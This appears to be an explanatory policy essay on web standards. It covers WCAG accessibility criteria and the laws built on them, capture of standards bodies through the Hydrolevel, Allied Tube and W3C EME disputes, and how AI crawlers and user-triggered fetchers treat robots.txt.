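WCAG's four principles are that content must be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. Robust means that browsers and assistive software can interpret the content. Each principle has success criteria, which a page either meets or doesn't. Each criterion is rated A (the most basic), AA or AAA (the strictest). To conform at level AA, which most laws require, a page must meet every A and AA criterion. The current version, WCAG 2.2, has 55 of these.

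Many criteria work like an interface standard. A blind shopper may use a screen reader, a program that reads pages aloud. If the code doesn't label the box for her postcode, the program can tell her only that there is a box.

Other criteria concern what people see. Criterion 1.4.3, at level AA, requires a contrast ratio of at least 4.5 between text and its background, or 3 for large text. The formula is:

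`contrast ratio = (L1 + 0.05) / (L2 + 0.05)`

L1 is the luminance of the lighter colour and L2 that of the darker, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. The 0.05 allows for light reflecting off the screen. Black on white gives 1.05 / 0.05, or 21, the highest possible ratio.

Screens store a colour as amounts of red, green and blue from 0 to 255. The luminance calculation divides each amount by 255 to get c, then computes ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4, except for very dark values, which use a simpler formula. Luminance is the sum of the three results, with red weighted by 0.2126, green by 0.7152 and blue by 0.0722, because the eye is most sensitive to green.

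For a light grey with red, green and blue values of 153, c is 0.6 and the formula gives 0.319 for each colour. The weights add up to 1, so the luminance is also 0.319. On a white background the contrast ratio is 1.05 / 0.369, or 2.85, which fails even for large text.

| Grey text on white (amount of each colour) | Luminance | Ratio | Result at level AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153 | 0.319 | 2.85 | Fails |
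| 119 | 0.184 | 4.48 | Passes for large text only |
| 118 | 0.181 | 4.54 | Passes |

Hardly anyone could tell the last two greys apart, but a program can apply the rule identically to a million pages. It can't check every criterion this way. A program can detect whether a photo has alternative text, the description that a screen reader reads aloud in place of the image, but it can't reliably judge whether the description is useful.

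### Eight years of measurement

Every year since 2019, WebAIM, an accessibility organisation at Utah State University, has run an automated checker on the home pages of the million most popular websites. It found WCAG failures on 97.8% of them in 2019. The share peaked at 98.1% in 2020, then fell a little every year to 94.8% in 2025, before rising to 95.9% in 2026. *This, Still Not for Everyone* (Ott, 2026) collects these results.

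Ott thinks a statistician would call the 2026 rise normal variation. The rise is too large to be sampling error, since one percentage point is about 10,000 sites, but larger pages could explain it without sites having become more careless. *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (WebAIM, 2026) reported that errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1. The average home page also grew by about 14%, from 1,257 elements (WebAIM, 2025) to 1,437 a year later (Lancaster and Cutmore, *The WebAIM Million Report 2026*). Errors per hundred elements therefore fell slightly, from 4.1 to 3.9.

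The checker detects only some kinds of failure, so the share of pages that fully conform must be lower than these figures imply. But a single low-contrast caption is enough to fail a page, and 23.4% of home pages had five errors or fewer in WebAIM's 2025 survey. The survey also covers only home pages, which tend to be crowded with images and promotions.

The errors are mostly basic. Six types make up 96% of them, and low-contrast text alone appeared on 83.9% of home pages in 2026. Another of the six is failing to state the page's language, which one short piece of code would fix. A transit agency soon hears about a broken feed, but an unlabelled checkout form still works for most of a shop's customers, and the shop may never learn why the few who can't use it leave.

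### How WCAG became law

In the United States, Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy and use accessible technology, and its standards have cited WCAG 2.0 at level AA since 2018. The Justice Department first proposed web rules under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) in 2010, withdrew them in 2017, and adopted a rule for state and local governments in April 2024. The rule incorporates the 2018 text of WCAG 2.1 at level AA by reference, which makes that text binding.

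Governments serving 50,000 people or more had until 24 April 2026 to comply. Four days before that deadline, the Department of Justice's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) moved it to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments and special districts now have until 26 April 2028.

The department said it had overestimated governments' staff and technology, and that generative AI couldn't yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale. Because the ADA lets individuals sue, the department couldn't simply decline to enforce the rule, so it moved the compliance date. It also objected that WCAG links to explanatory pages that W3C can change at any time. This objection is weak because W3C treats those pages as guidance and the rule fixes the text of the criteria. Before the extension, one disability organisation had argued against any delay because the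 rule had already been under consideration for 14 years. The department estimated that the delay would save $2.8 billion, but it couldn't quantify the lost benefits. It may now also propose changes to the substance of the rule.

The Justice Department has never set a technical standard for web accessibility for private businesses. People sue businesses under the ADA's general ban on discrimination, often citing WCAG. *The State of ADA App and Web Accessibility Lawsuits in 2024*, by UsableNet, which sells accessibility services, counted about 4,600 suits in 2023. Ten law firms filed 84% of them. UsableNet counted more than 5,000 suits in 2025, according to Access Risk Snapshot's *What The Main Sources Measure*.

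If each of those 5,000 suits had hit a different failing site among the 436,000 .com home pages in WebAIM's 2025 sample, the chance of a suit would have been about 1% a year. At $20,000 per settlement, the expected penalty would be about $200 a year, far less than most repairs cost. UsableNet's head of innovation conceded, in The Economist's *An explosion of lawsuits is not making websites more accessible*, that large companies may see settling as cheap compared with doing the work properly. A quarter of the companies sued in 2023 had faced an earlier web accessibility suit, so many of them had probably settled without fixing much. Some lawyers on the disability side are also unhappy with the suits. An accessibility lawyer argues on the site LFLegal that many recent ones aren't civil rights suits at all.

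The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025 to online shops and a range of other consumer services, though it exempts service providers with fewer than ten employees and under €2 million in turnover. A company that follows the harmonised European standard, EN 301 549, is presumed to comply with the Act. That standard largely builds on WCAG 2.1, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026).

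French disability associations brought the first court cases. In May 2026 a court in Lille found the supermarket group Auchan's online shop inaccessible but dismissed the claim. It held that the law did not apply because the company's revenue was below a €250 million threshold in older French legislation. The associations have appealed. In June a court in Caen ruled against Carrefour, which had reported 71.21% conformity in its own audit. Carrefour wanted the court to consider whether disabled people could use the service in practice, but the court insisted on checking each criterion and held that an online shop must be fully accessible.

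The court gave Carrefour six months, until early December 2026, to comply, after which it owes €500 for every day it falls short. That comes to €182,500 a year for a company with revenue of about €90 billion, according to the accessibility software firm Silktide (2026). Norway has set a higher daily penalty of 50,000 kroner, about €4,500, for a public health portal.

As with Internet Explorer's cookie filter, companies that admit to a problem can also be the ones that get caught. The Caen court relied on Carrefour's own audit, and Taylor Wessing reports that German businesses that told the regulator in 2025 about non-compliant parts of their sites are now getting follow-up questions. StoreA11y's *Accessibility of French online shops* (2026) found that 91% of 537 shops published no accessibility statement, although the law requires one. StoreA11y sells scans, so it benefits from bad results,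 but a missing statement is fairly easy to verify. France's consumer authority has begun its own checks of online shops and expects first results in early 2027, according to Deboisière (2026) in *Accessibilité numérique*.

### What the mandates changed

At first sight, mandates look very effective. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, home pages on .gov addresses, which US governments use, averaged 19.6 errors, compared with 51 for all pages and 71.2 for shopping sites. Think Digital Partners' *Councils lead UK on digital accessibility* (2025) similarly reports that more than 90% of council sites in England, Scotland and Wales scored at least 90 out of 100, while 79% of travel sites needed improvement.

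But government sites differ from shops in other ways. They carry few adverts, and WebAIM found more errors than average on pages using almost any of the common ad systems. A tax office also has less reason than a fashion shop to fill its home page with pictures.

Norway allows a closer comparison because it applied accessibility rules to public and private sites from July 2014 but exempted existing sites until 2021. For *Digital barriers on Norwegian websites 2018* (2019), the Authority for Universal Design of ICT ran the same checks on 278 covered and exempt sites. Covered sites passed 62% of the checks and exempt sites 57%. This gap may overstate the law's effect, because newer sites probably use better tools anyway. The gap between public and private sites was larger, at 65% to 57%, though the same law applied to both sectors. The authority suggests that public bodies knew the rules better.

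A later study, *Does the law make a difference?* (Inal and Torkildsby, 2025), followed every Norwegian municipality's website before, at and after a 2023 legal deadline. The sites improved, but most still had violations a year after the deadline. Without a comparison group, it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the law.

The British monitoring programme gives the clearest evidence of what works. Regulations from 2018 oblige public bodies to make their sites accessible. In the Government Digital Service's *Accessibility monitoring of public sector websites and mobile apps* (2024), auditors gave 1,151 sites a short test, partly automated and partly by hand. Only ten had no issues, and 77.3% had contrast failures, about the same as the 79.1% of home pages in WebAIM's 2025 survey. (The British test covered several pages per site, so it had more chances to find one.)

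The auditors then sent each organisation a list of its faults and normally gave it 12 weeks to fix them. Across all the programme's tests, organisations fixed 55.3% of the issues. Only 12.4% were still there on retesting, and most of the rest were on pages that no longer existed or at organisations that never replied. Each organisation's legal duty was the same as before, but auditors had now checked its site and would check it again, and an equality regulator was the next step if nothing happened.

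US federal agencies have had an accessibility duty for much longer, and their results show that a duty doesn't ensure conformance when nobody checks. In GSA's *Understanding Federal ICT Accessibility Outcomes*, a government-wide assessment for 2025, about half of agencies said they don't routinely test their technology. The average conformance score was 1.96 on a five-point scale.

Sites can score well on automated accessibility checks and still be hard for older people to use. In *Legally Mandated, but Still Inaccessible*, Inal, Shalawadi and Papachristos (2026) ran an automated checker on the Norwegian banking, health, shopping and government sites that older people use, and each category averaged above 92 out of 100. They also asked 294 people aged 55 to 90 what kept them from using online services more, and 29% named a lack of support, 27% fear of making mistakes and 26% the complexity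 of the services. Only 11% mentioned visual problems such as small print. The survey was online, so it probably missed the people who struggle most. Some of the complaints, such as confusing jargon, do match WCAG criteria, but the criteria on unusual words and reading level are AAA, which these laws don't require.

### Buying the appearance of compliance

A site owner who doesn't want to repair the code can buy an overlay, also called a widget. This script adds a button for changing settings such as text size and colours. Some vendors also claim that their overlays repair the code as the page loads.

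Passing an automated checker is much easier than helping a blind visitor. WebAIM's 2025 survey found that 13.4% of images with alternative text had questionable text, such as the word "image", a file name or a repeat of the words beside the picture. A checker that looks only for missing text passes all of these, much as Internet Explorer accepted `HONK` as a privacy policy. Software that automatically fills in missing text can therefore improve a site's score without helping its visitors.

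Overlays haven't kept their buyers out of court either. UsableNet counted 700 suits in 2023 against sites that had an overlay, about 15% of its total. UsableNet's *2024 Year End ADA Web Lawsuit Report* (2024) put the number of companies with overlays sued in 2024 at 1,023, including an estimate for December. Many of the complaints named the overlay's own features as barriers. UsableNet has a commercial interest here. Its figures show that overlays give little protection, but not that they make a suit more likely, since that depends on how many sites have one.

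In January 2025 the FTC announced that accessiBe, one of the best-known overlay companies, would pay $1 million to settle allegations that it had misled customers by claiming its AI tool could make any website comply with WCAG. The settlement bars the company from making that claim without evidence. It does not protect shops that bought the tool from lawsuits by their visitors.

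## Disputes over who controls a standard

A shop that buys an accessibility overlay leaves WCAG unchanged, but a company with more at stake can try to control a standard by getting its own people into the group that writes or interprets it. Companies did this to harm competitors in two cases that reached the US Supreme Court, one over a boiler device and one over plastic tubing. In 2017, critics accused film and technology companies of something similar when W3C adopted a copy-protection standard for browsers, though that case is much less clear.

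### Hydrolevel and the boiler letter

A heating boiler can explode if its water runs too low, so boilers carry a device that cuts off the fuel first. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the US market for these cutoffs for decades, with a bulb that sank as the water fell. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling a fixed probe instead. Boiler water surges and bubbles, and its level often dips below the probe for a moment, so Hydrolevel added a short delay to avoid needless shutdowns.

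Buyers cared whether a cutoff met the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit with over 90,000 members. The code was advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. The facts of the dispute come from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982).

In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, a Brooklyn gas company. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking whether a cutoff with a time delay met the code, and worded it so that the answer would be no. Another McDonnell & Miller executive sent it. ASME's office forwarded the letter to Hardin as chairman, and he answered it. By treating his reply as "unofficial",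 he avoided consulting the rest of the subcommittee. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it, and ASME sent it out on its letterhead.

In his reply, Hardin condemned time delays because the water might reach a dangerous level before the fuel stopped. This was bad engineering, because a device with a delay can be safe if its probe is high enough. The code required the fuel to stop by the time the water fell to the lowest visible point on the gauge. If the water can drop 2 cm during the delay, a probe 3 cm above that point still cuts the fuel with 1 cm to spare. But McDonnell & Miller's salesmen now told customers that Hydrolevel's device failed the code.

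When Hydrolevel complained in 1972, James was chairing the subcommittee, and he suggested a warning paragraph for ASME's reply. The reply conceded that the code didn't prohibit delays but also "confirmed the intent" of the first letter. Customers stayed wary. ASME investigated after a newspaper article in 1974, but it failed to discover that James had helped write the original question and concluded that all its officials had acted properly. Senate testimony revealed his role in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial it sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

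ITT, which now owned McDonnell & Miller, settled, as did Hardin's employer, an insurance company that ITT also controlled. ASME went to trial. It argued that it had never approved the scheme, that the men had acted for their employers rather than for ASME, and that a non-profit shouldn't pay triple damages. The Supreme Court ruled against it six to three. Five of the six justices in the majority held that a standards body is liable when its officials break antitrust law using the authority it appears to have given them. They reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have a reason to avoid finding out what its volunteers were doing.

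Justice Powell's dissent was right that the wrong party paid the most. The two companies behind the scheme paid $800,000 between them, while the trial court ordered ASME to pay over $7 million. An appeals court found that sum excessive, and ASME eventually settled for $4.75 million. Powell also noted that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about this one code. That is about 100 each working day, far more than a volunteer committee could vote on, which probably explains why a chairman could answer alone.

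Powell was less convincing when he predicted that associations couldn't protect themselves and might stop answering questions. ASME had already begun publishing its answers so anyone could spot a bad one, and had corrected a few as a result. Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, reports that other standards bodies also tightened their procedures. At the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a formal interpretation now has to answer a yes-or-no question, and the whole panel votes on it.

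### Allied Tube and the packed meeting

NFPA publishes the National Electrical Code. A 1982 survey found that 26 of 51 jurisdictions (the states and Washington, DC) had made the code law without changes, and another 19 had adopted it with amendments. A company that kept a rival's product out of the code could therefore keep it out of many buildings.

Carlon, a division of Indian Head, made plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls. Allied Tube was the largest American producer of steel conduit. In 1978 Carlon asked NFPA to add its product to the code. An expert panel refused, then changed its mind in December 1979 after Carlon supplied more evidence and field demonstrations. The proposal then needed the votes of a simple majority of the members present at NFPA's annual meeting in May 1980.

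The Second Circuit's *Indian Head Inc v. Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation* (1987) reports that Allied spent over $100,000, about $650 a vote, to enrol 155 new members and bring them to the meeting, among them sales agents and the wife of its national sales director. With the other steel companies' recruits, the steel side had 230 votes. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell people how to vote, and few of Allied's recruits had the technical documents they needed to follow the debate. The motion to send Carlon's proposal back to the panel passed by 394 to 390. Without the 230 votes, it would have lost by 164 to 390.

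Carlon sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in lost profits, a figure that antitrust law triples. Allied's main defence was that it had been trying to influence legislation, since many governments copied the code. US antitrust law generally doesn't apply to lobbying the government, even by a company that wants to crush a rival. The trial judge agreed with Allied and threw out the verdict. The appeals court restored it, reasoning that NFPA's members, unlike legislators, don't answer to voters. Allied could have lobbied the states and cities directly, and over half of those in its own survey had amended or rejected the code. The Supreme Court affirmed the appeals court's decision in 1988 by seven votes to two, according to Ballotpedia's *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*.

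Allied also argued that it had a real safety concern, and it probably did. Burning plastic conduit can give off toxic smoke, which matters most in tall buildings, and both sides accepted that the concern had some objective basis. The 1984 edition of the code allowed plastic conduit only in buildings under three storeys. But the appeals court held that being right about safety did not excuse packing the vote. The Department of Justice and FTC's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae* sensibly distinguished vote-packing from giving a standards body accurate information about the dangers of a competitor's product, which would generally be legal. Allied could have made the same objection by sending an engineer with test results.

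This protection may be weaker once a government has adopted the standard, which is also when capture does the most damage. Carlon claimed only for the harm that exclusion from the code did to its reputation with buyers, not for the harm from governments turning the code into law. In 2023 another appeals court dismissed a claim by Geomatrix, which sells wastewater systems, that two competitors and the standards body NSF International had used false statements to try to push its products out of a certification standard, according to Shearman's *Sixth Circuit Applies Noerr-Pennington To Private Standard-Setting Organization* (2023). The court held that any harm came from the state regulators who relied on the standard, so the lobbying behind it was protected.

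### Encrypted Media Extensions

The W3C dispute over Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) involved no concealment. EME lets a web page play a film that the publisher has encrypted to prevent copying. The page asks the browser for a decryption module, a closed program that the browser maker has agreed to support. The module requests a licence, the page fetches one from the film service, and the module unlocks the video. W3C standardised the exchange between the page and the browser but left the module undefined.

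The most serious objection was that security researchers could be sued for breaking into these modules to look for flaws. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans people from bypassing copy protection, even in some cases where they don't infringe copyright. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group and W3C member, offered to drop its opposition if members promised not to use such laws unless they also had another legal claim. A company could still sue a film pirate for copyright infringement, but it couldn't sue a researcher who had only bypassed the copy protection.

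W3C tried several times to get its members to agree on a promise of this kind and failed. Its *Disposition of Comments for Encrypted Media Extensions and Director's decision* (July 2017) grouped the objections under seven headings and answered each. Tim Berners-Lee, as W3C's director, decided that a minority's demand for the promise shouldn't block work that members had approved. He agreed with a complaint that encrypted films would be hard to preserve, but considered this a problem with copyright law.

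EFF (2017) appealed, arguing that W3C had never put the promise itself to its members. The members then voted 58.4% in favour of publishing EME and 30.8% against, with 10.8% abstaining, according to HTML Goodies' *W3C Recommends DRM Standard for HTML5* (2017). W3C published the standard on 18 September and EFF resigned. In its resignation letter, EFF accused a core of supporters of imposing their will on everyone else. It also wrote that many members' representatives had privately called EME a terrible idea and wished their employers were on the other side. EFF was not neutral and named nobody, but the claim is plausible because W3C representatives vote on behalf of their employers.

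Berners-Lee had defended his position that February in W3C's *On EME in HTML5*. He argued that W3C couldn't forbid anything, and that if it rejected EME, browser makers would build the same thing outside W3C, or film companies would move viewers to their own apps, which can collect much more about them. In a browser, the decryption module could at least run in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach, though he admitted that EME didn't require one.

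Campaigners replied in Day Against DRM's *Response to Tim Berners-Lee's defeatist post about DRM in Web standards* that Berners-Lee had the power to refuse W3C's approval and that giving it would make copy protection look legitimate. The disagreement depends on how much that approval was worth to the companies. Berners-Lee was probably right that refusing it wouldn't have stopped them. Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a "Recommendation or Web Standard"* expected publication to change little commercially because the market had already moved. But this also weakens the case for publishing without the promise, since W3C was endorsing something that would have existed anyway. The companies had rejected the promise throughout, so W3C most likely had to choose between keeping its principles and endorsing the specification.

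I would hesitate to call this capture in the sense of the boiler letter.

The companies argued openly and won a majority, and W3C published the objections. Still, most of the people who would be worse off, such as researchers outside member organisations, had no vote.

### How the safeguards performed

Besides the openness, balance and route of appeal that OMB asks for, standards bodies usually record objections and set rules on patents.

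NFPA's balance rule worked where it applied. No interest could hold more than a third of the seats on an expert panel, and Carlon won over its panel with evidence. But the rule didn't cover the annual meeting, where open participation let Allied pay to bring in voters. In 1980, members could vote 30 days after joining. NFPA changed its rules after the Allied vote, and for the meeting on 25 June 2026, voters had to have joined by 25 December 2025, according to NFSA's *2026 NFPA Technical Meeting Voting Guide* (2026). That makes a last-minute recruiting drive much harder, though a company could still recruit voters further in advance.

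Recorded objections helped somewhat at W3C. Berners-Lee had the editors gather the privacy and security requirements for decryption modules into one section and clarify that captions must stay usable. The objectors didn't get the promise they wanted, but outsiders can read W3C's reasons and judge them. Hydrolevel had no such record, and it learned of Hardin's letter months later from a former customer.

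Appeals were the least effective safeguard. James helped shape ASME's answer to the complaint about his own scheme. NFPA's board found that Allied had "circumvented but not violated" the rules and rejected Carlon's appeal. At W3C, the appeal went to the same members whose disagreement had caused the dispute. Hydrolevel and Carlon got relief only from a court, and Hydrolevel was out of business by then.

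Patent rules stop a company from steering a standard towards technology it owns and then charging everyone who uses the standard. W3C asks companies that work on a standard to license the patents it needs without royalties. The EFF wanted to extend this policy to copy-protection law, but the members refused. The policy covers patents, but not other legal rights that can keep people from using or studying a standard.

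### Why paid delegates keep an advantage

Suppose a rule about AI agents would earn one large developer an extra $2 million a year and cost each of 5 million users $1. Sending an engineer to the meetings costs $150,000 a year. The developer sends one, and no user does, although the users together lose $5 million. A consumer group could represent them, but it would have to raise the money from people who would each lose only $1.

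Balance rules limit each side's votes, but they don't stop one side from doing more of the work. A delegate with time to write the first draft, answer comments and attend every call has a lot of influence before anyone votes. In 1973, after the boiler letter, a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James because of his skill in getting code bodies to "legislate" in the company's favour. The executive called this a planned strategy and cited a market share above 70% as proof that it worked.

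Delegates' interests sometimes align with the public's. The National Fire Sprinkler Association has more than 90 members and staff on NFPA committees. In 2026 it urged voters to require sprinklers in buildings converted into small care homes, which would protect vulnerable residents and increase sprinkler sales. The number of voters can be small enough for an organised group to affect the result. One motion that year, on the code for filling stations and repair garages, passed by 128 votes to 73, according to NFPA's *2026 Technical Meeting Voting Results* (2026).

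Excluding companies would be a mistake, because they often pay for the evidence. Carlon's demonstrations changed the panel's mind, and Allied fairly argued that the threat of triple damages might discourage companies from paying for safety research. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011), from the American Society of Civil Engineers, describes participation by people with a financial interest as ethical if the committee is balanced and everyone discloses their interests.

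Balanced representation will be harder to define for AI agents than it was for bank data. The CFPB could require FDX to seat equal numbers of data holders and data recipients because most companies were clearly one or the other. Google makes a browser, AI models and some of the most visited websites, so it could plausibly be grouped with either the agent developers or the services that agents visit. A benefits office would belong only with the services, and it might not have staff available to attend.

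## robots.txt: a request to crawlers and its limits with AI assistants

A website owner who wants to keep software away from some pages can list them in a plain text file called robots.txt, which sits at a fixed address on the site. A crawler, a program that downloads pages on its own schedule, should read the file before it loads anything else. A benefits office might publish this one:

```
User-agent: *
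Disallow: /account/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
Allow: /guides/
```

The star covers every crawler that the file doesn't name, so those crawlers should stay out of the account pages. GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, should load only the guides. Both lines in GPTBot's group match the address `/guides/housing`, but the longer match takes precedence, so GPTBot may load that page. A crawler with its own group ignores the star group, so if the office had written only `Allow: /` for GPTBot, it would have opened the account pages to GPTBot too, probably by accident.

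The software engineer Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt in 1994, a year after the first known web crawler appeared. The IETF did not publish it as a standard, RFC 9309, until September 2022. RFC 9309 states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation. A crawler can read a rule that disallows a page and load the page anyway, and it can identify itself by any name.

Search engines still had good reasons to obey robots.txt. They needed pages to index and website owners wanted visitors, so few owners blocked Google altogether. The pages owners blocked were often useless to search engines, such as shopping baskets, so search engines lost little by obeying.

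An assistant that answers from a page may never send the reader there, so the website gets less in return for being crawled. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2025), Liu, Luo and colleagues tracked 51,605 popular sites and found that over 10% explicitly refused AI crawlers once companies had announced the crawlers' names. Some later lifted the restrictions, probably because they had signed licensing deals. Owners of smaller sites often don't know they can refuse, and 59% of the 203 professional artists in the same study had never heard of robots.txt.

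### What crawlers do when a site refuses them

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, measured obedience at Duke University. They collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 of the university's websites over 40 days in early 2025. On one busy site they also ran an experiment, using four versions of robots.txt for two weeks each:

1. The university's usual file closed three addresses to everyone.
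2. The next version also asked every bot to wait 30 seconds between pages. (RFC 9309 has no such rule, but many sites use it.)
3. Another limited most bots to a single folder.
4. The strictest version refused most bots every page.

Eight bots, including the Google and Bing search crawlers, kept their normal access in the last two versions at the university's request.

The compliance score is the share of a bot's behaviour that follows the rule. Suppose the rule sets a minimum delay between page loads, and a bot loads pages at 0, 10, 50 and 60 seconds. The gaps are 10, 40 and 10 seconds. Only the 40-second gap is long enough, so the score is 1/3, or 0.33. If a site refuses all crawling, a bot may request only robots.txt. A bot that requests that file 5 times and other pages 15 times scores 5/20, or 0.25.

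The average scores were 0.618 for the delay, 0.314 for limited access and 0.261 for full refusal. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because many bots already waited 30 seconds between pages before anyone asked them to. The researchers tested whether 27 bots changed their behaviour when the rule changed. Only 6 became significantly more compliant when the site asked for the delay, compared with 12 when it limited access and 12 when it refused them entirely.

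The averages also give more weight to bots that make more requests, and a bot that ignores a refusal makes more requests than one that obeys. If the study's nine categories of bot count equally, limited access and full refusal both score 0.38. The score of 0.186 for search engines under full refusal probably includes some crawlers that the file allowed, since every search crawler on the researchers' list of non-exempt bots scored at least 0.36. Without that category, the overall refusal score rises only to about 0.3, so most of the requests still broke the rule.

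Liu and colleagues, based mainly at the University of California, San Diego, ran a smaller test on their own websites. The operators of six of the AI crawlers that visited had promised to obey robots.txt, and all six crawlers did. The table compares the two studies for some well-known bots.

| Bot | Delay (Duke) | Limited access (Duke) | Full refusal (Duke) | San Diego test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
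| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 0.634 | 0.305 | 1.000 | Obeyed |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 0.480 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Obeyed |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, users' questions) | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 | Obeyed |
| Amazonbot (Amazon, AI search) | 0.973 | 1.000 | 1.000 | Obeyed |
| Applebot (Apple, AI search) | 0.841 | 0.444 | 0.043 | Obeyed |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity, AI search) | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.202 | No result |
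| Bytespider (ByteDance, training) | 0.398 | 0.000 | 0.028 | Ignored it |

The studies agree about most of these bots. In both, OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers obeyed an outright refusal, and Bytespider, whose owner made no promise, ignored it. The studies disagree about Applebot. It was one of the busiest bots at Duke, and Apple had promised it would comply, yet about 96% of its requests under full refusal were for forbidden pages. The Duke experiment covered one site and tested each version of robots.txt in a different two-week period, so Applebot might have been working from an old copy of the file. The San Diego result could also be unrepresentative, since a crawler may behave differently on a small test site.

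Neither study gives much reason to expect compliance from programs that don't belong to a well-known company. In the Duke study, when robots.txt refused all access, browsers running without a screen, which scrapers often use, scored 0.011 for compliance, and requests from a popular Python library scored 0.007. Nobody has made any promises on behalf of these programs, and a site owner can't tell who is running them.

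Some violations of robots.txt might come from impostors. Any program can call itself Googlebot, and its operator has a reason to do this on a site that gives Googlebot special access. Kim and colleagues looked for bots that sent over 90% of their traffic from one network, and treated the rest of that traffic as suspect. They flagged 18 bots, but few of the visits were suspect. For Googlebot it was 33 of 9,103 visits (0.4%), and for the Chinese search crawler Baiduspider it was 381 of 15,132 (2.5%). The university's security tools had probably removed other impostors already. Spoofing on this scale could lower a bot's score from 1 to 0.96, but not to 0.043.

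Many bots also read robots.txt too rarely or not at all. In the full-refusal test, 15 of 47 bots never loaded it. Google's convention, which others often follow, is to check every 24 hours, but fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked again within a week.

A low share of requests for robots.txt is not evidence that crawlers neglect the file, because a crawler needs to load it only once before it loads thousands of pages. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports a finding by the analytics firm ScalePost that only 0.15% of roughly a billion requests by the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI over 30 days were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or nearly 1,000 a day for each of the 50 or so publishers ScalePost tracked, which is plenty.

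### Visits that a person asked for

Unlike the other OpenAI bot in the table, ChatGPT-User is a user-triggered fetcher, a program that loads a web page because a person asked an AI assistant something. In early 2025 it complied with a full refusal. During the two weeks when the Duke site refused it all access, it made 1,126 requests, all for robots.txt.

In December 2025 OpenAI changed its crawler documentation to say that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User, since a person starts the visit. Google's documentation similarly says that user-triggered fetchers generally ignore robots.txt. In March 2026 Google added Google-Agent, which browses and acts on websites for a user, to its list of these fetchers. Anthropic, by contrast, tells site owners that they can use robots.txt to block Claude-User, its equivalent of ChatGPT-User.

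OpenAI and Google have a reasonable argument. Web browsers don't read robots.txt, because the user decides which page to open. If a woman may open the benefits office's guide to housing support herself, it isn't obvious why the office should be able to stop her from having an assistant open it and read it to her. This could matter a great deal to a blind or elderly user.

The comparison with a browser gets weaker as the assistant does more by itself. It can load 20 pages that the user never sees to answer a single question, and if told to check for cancelled appointments every five minutes, it visits the site 288 times a day. The user asked for the result, but software chose the pages and the timing, much as a crawler does. The site still bears the cost of serving those pages and loses the visitor. RFC 9309 deals with crawlers and has no separate rule for these cases, so each company decides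 where crawling ends and a person's request begins.

Anthropic's policy puts it at a disadvantage. If a news site refuses all AI bots, ChatGPT may still be able to summarise an article when Claude can't, and some users will prefer the assistant that can. This is another case of the restraint problem, and the site owner gains little if only one company complies.

The measured rate of robots.txt violations depends on whether it includes pages that an AI assistant loads to answer a person's question. Suppose AI bots load 1,000 pages from a newspaper, 200 of which the newspaper has closed to them, and 150 of those 200 visits came from people's questions. The bypass rate is 20% if every visit to a closed page counts, but 5% if only visits by crawlers count. When a company stops applying robots.txt to the fetcher that handles people's questions, the higher figure rises and the lower one doesn't,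 though bots load the same closed pages under either count. TollBit, which publishes figures on AI bots that bypass robots.txt, sells publishers a way to charge those bots, so it benefits if publishers find the figures alarming.

### From asking to blocking

Site owners who don't trust robots.txt can block bots instead. Many sites use a reverse proxy, a service such as Cloudflare that receives every request before it reaches the site. The proxy checks each visitor's name and network address and looks for signs of automation. If it recognises an unwanted bot, it returns an error, a puzzle or fake content.

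Cloudflare added new controls over AI traffic in July 2026 and changed its default settings in September. These changes move many site owners further from asking bots to stay away and towards blocking them. Websites could ignore the Do Not Track signal that Microsoft switched on by default, but a bot can't ignore an error page. Because most owners keep the default settings, Cloudflare can affect an AI company's access to many sites at once.

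Liu and colleagues found that blocking bots protected sites better than robots.txt did, but still had gaps. The lists of bots to block were incomplete. Some companies publish their crawlers' network addresses, which helps a proxy recognise bots impersonating them, but others, including ByteDance and Anthropic, did not at the time of the study.

Site owners can't block Google from using a page for training without also blocking its search crawler. They can refuse AI training by naming Google-Extended in robots.txt, but no separate crawler uses that name. Google's ordinary crawlers fetch the pages, and Google then checks whether the owner has refused Google-Extended. An owner who wants to appear in Google Search but not in Google's training data has to let the crawler in and trust Google to honor the refusal.

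A proxy is also an imprecise tool for a public office. If the benefits office blocks everything that looks automated, it stops crawlers that overload its servers, but also the assistant that the woman sent to read the housing guide. The block may not stop an agent working inside her own browser, because its requests look like hers. The office would need a reliable way to tell agents apart, which is the purpose of signed requests.

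Cloudflare's interests overlap with those of site owners, since it sells them bot detection. But a site owner who leaves the default in place effectively lets Cloudflare decide which companies' software may read the site. This power is similar to the one browser makers have over certificate authorities.

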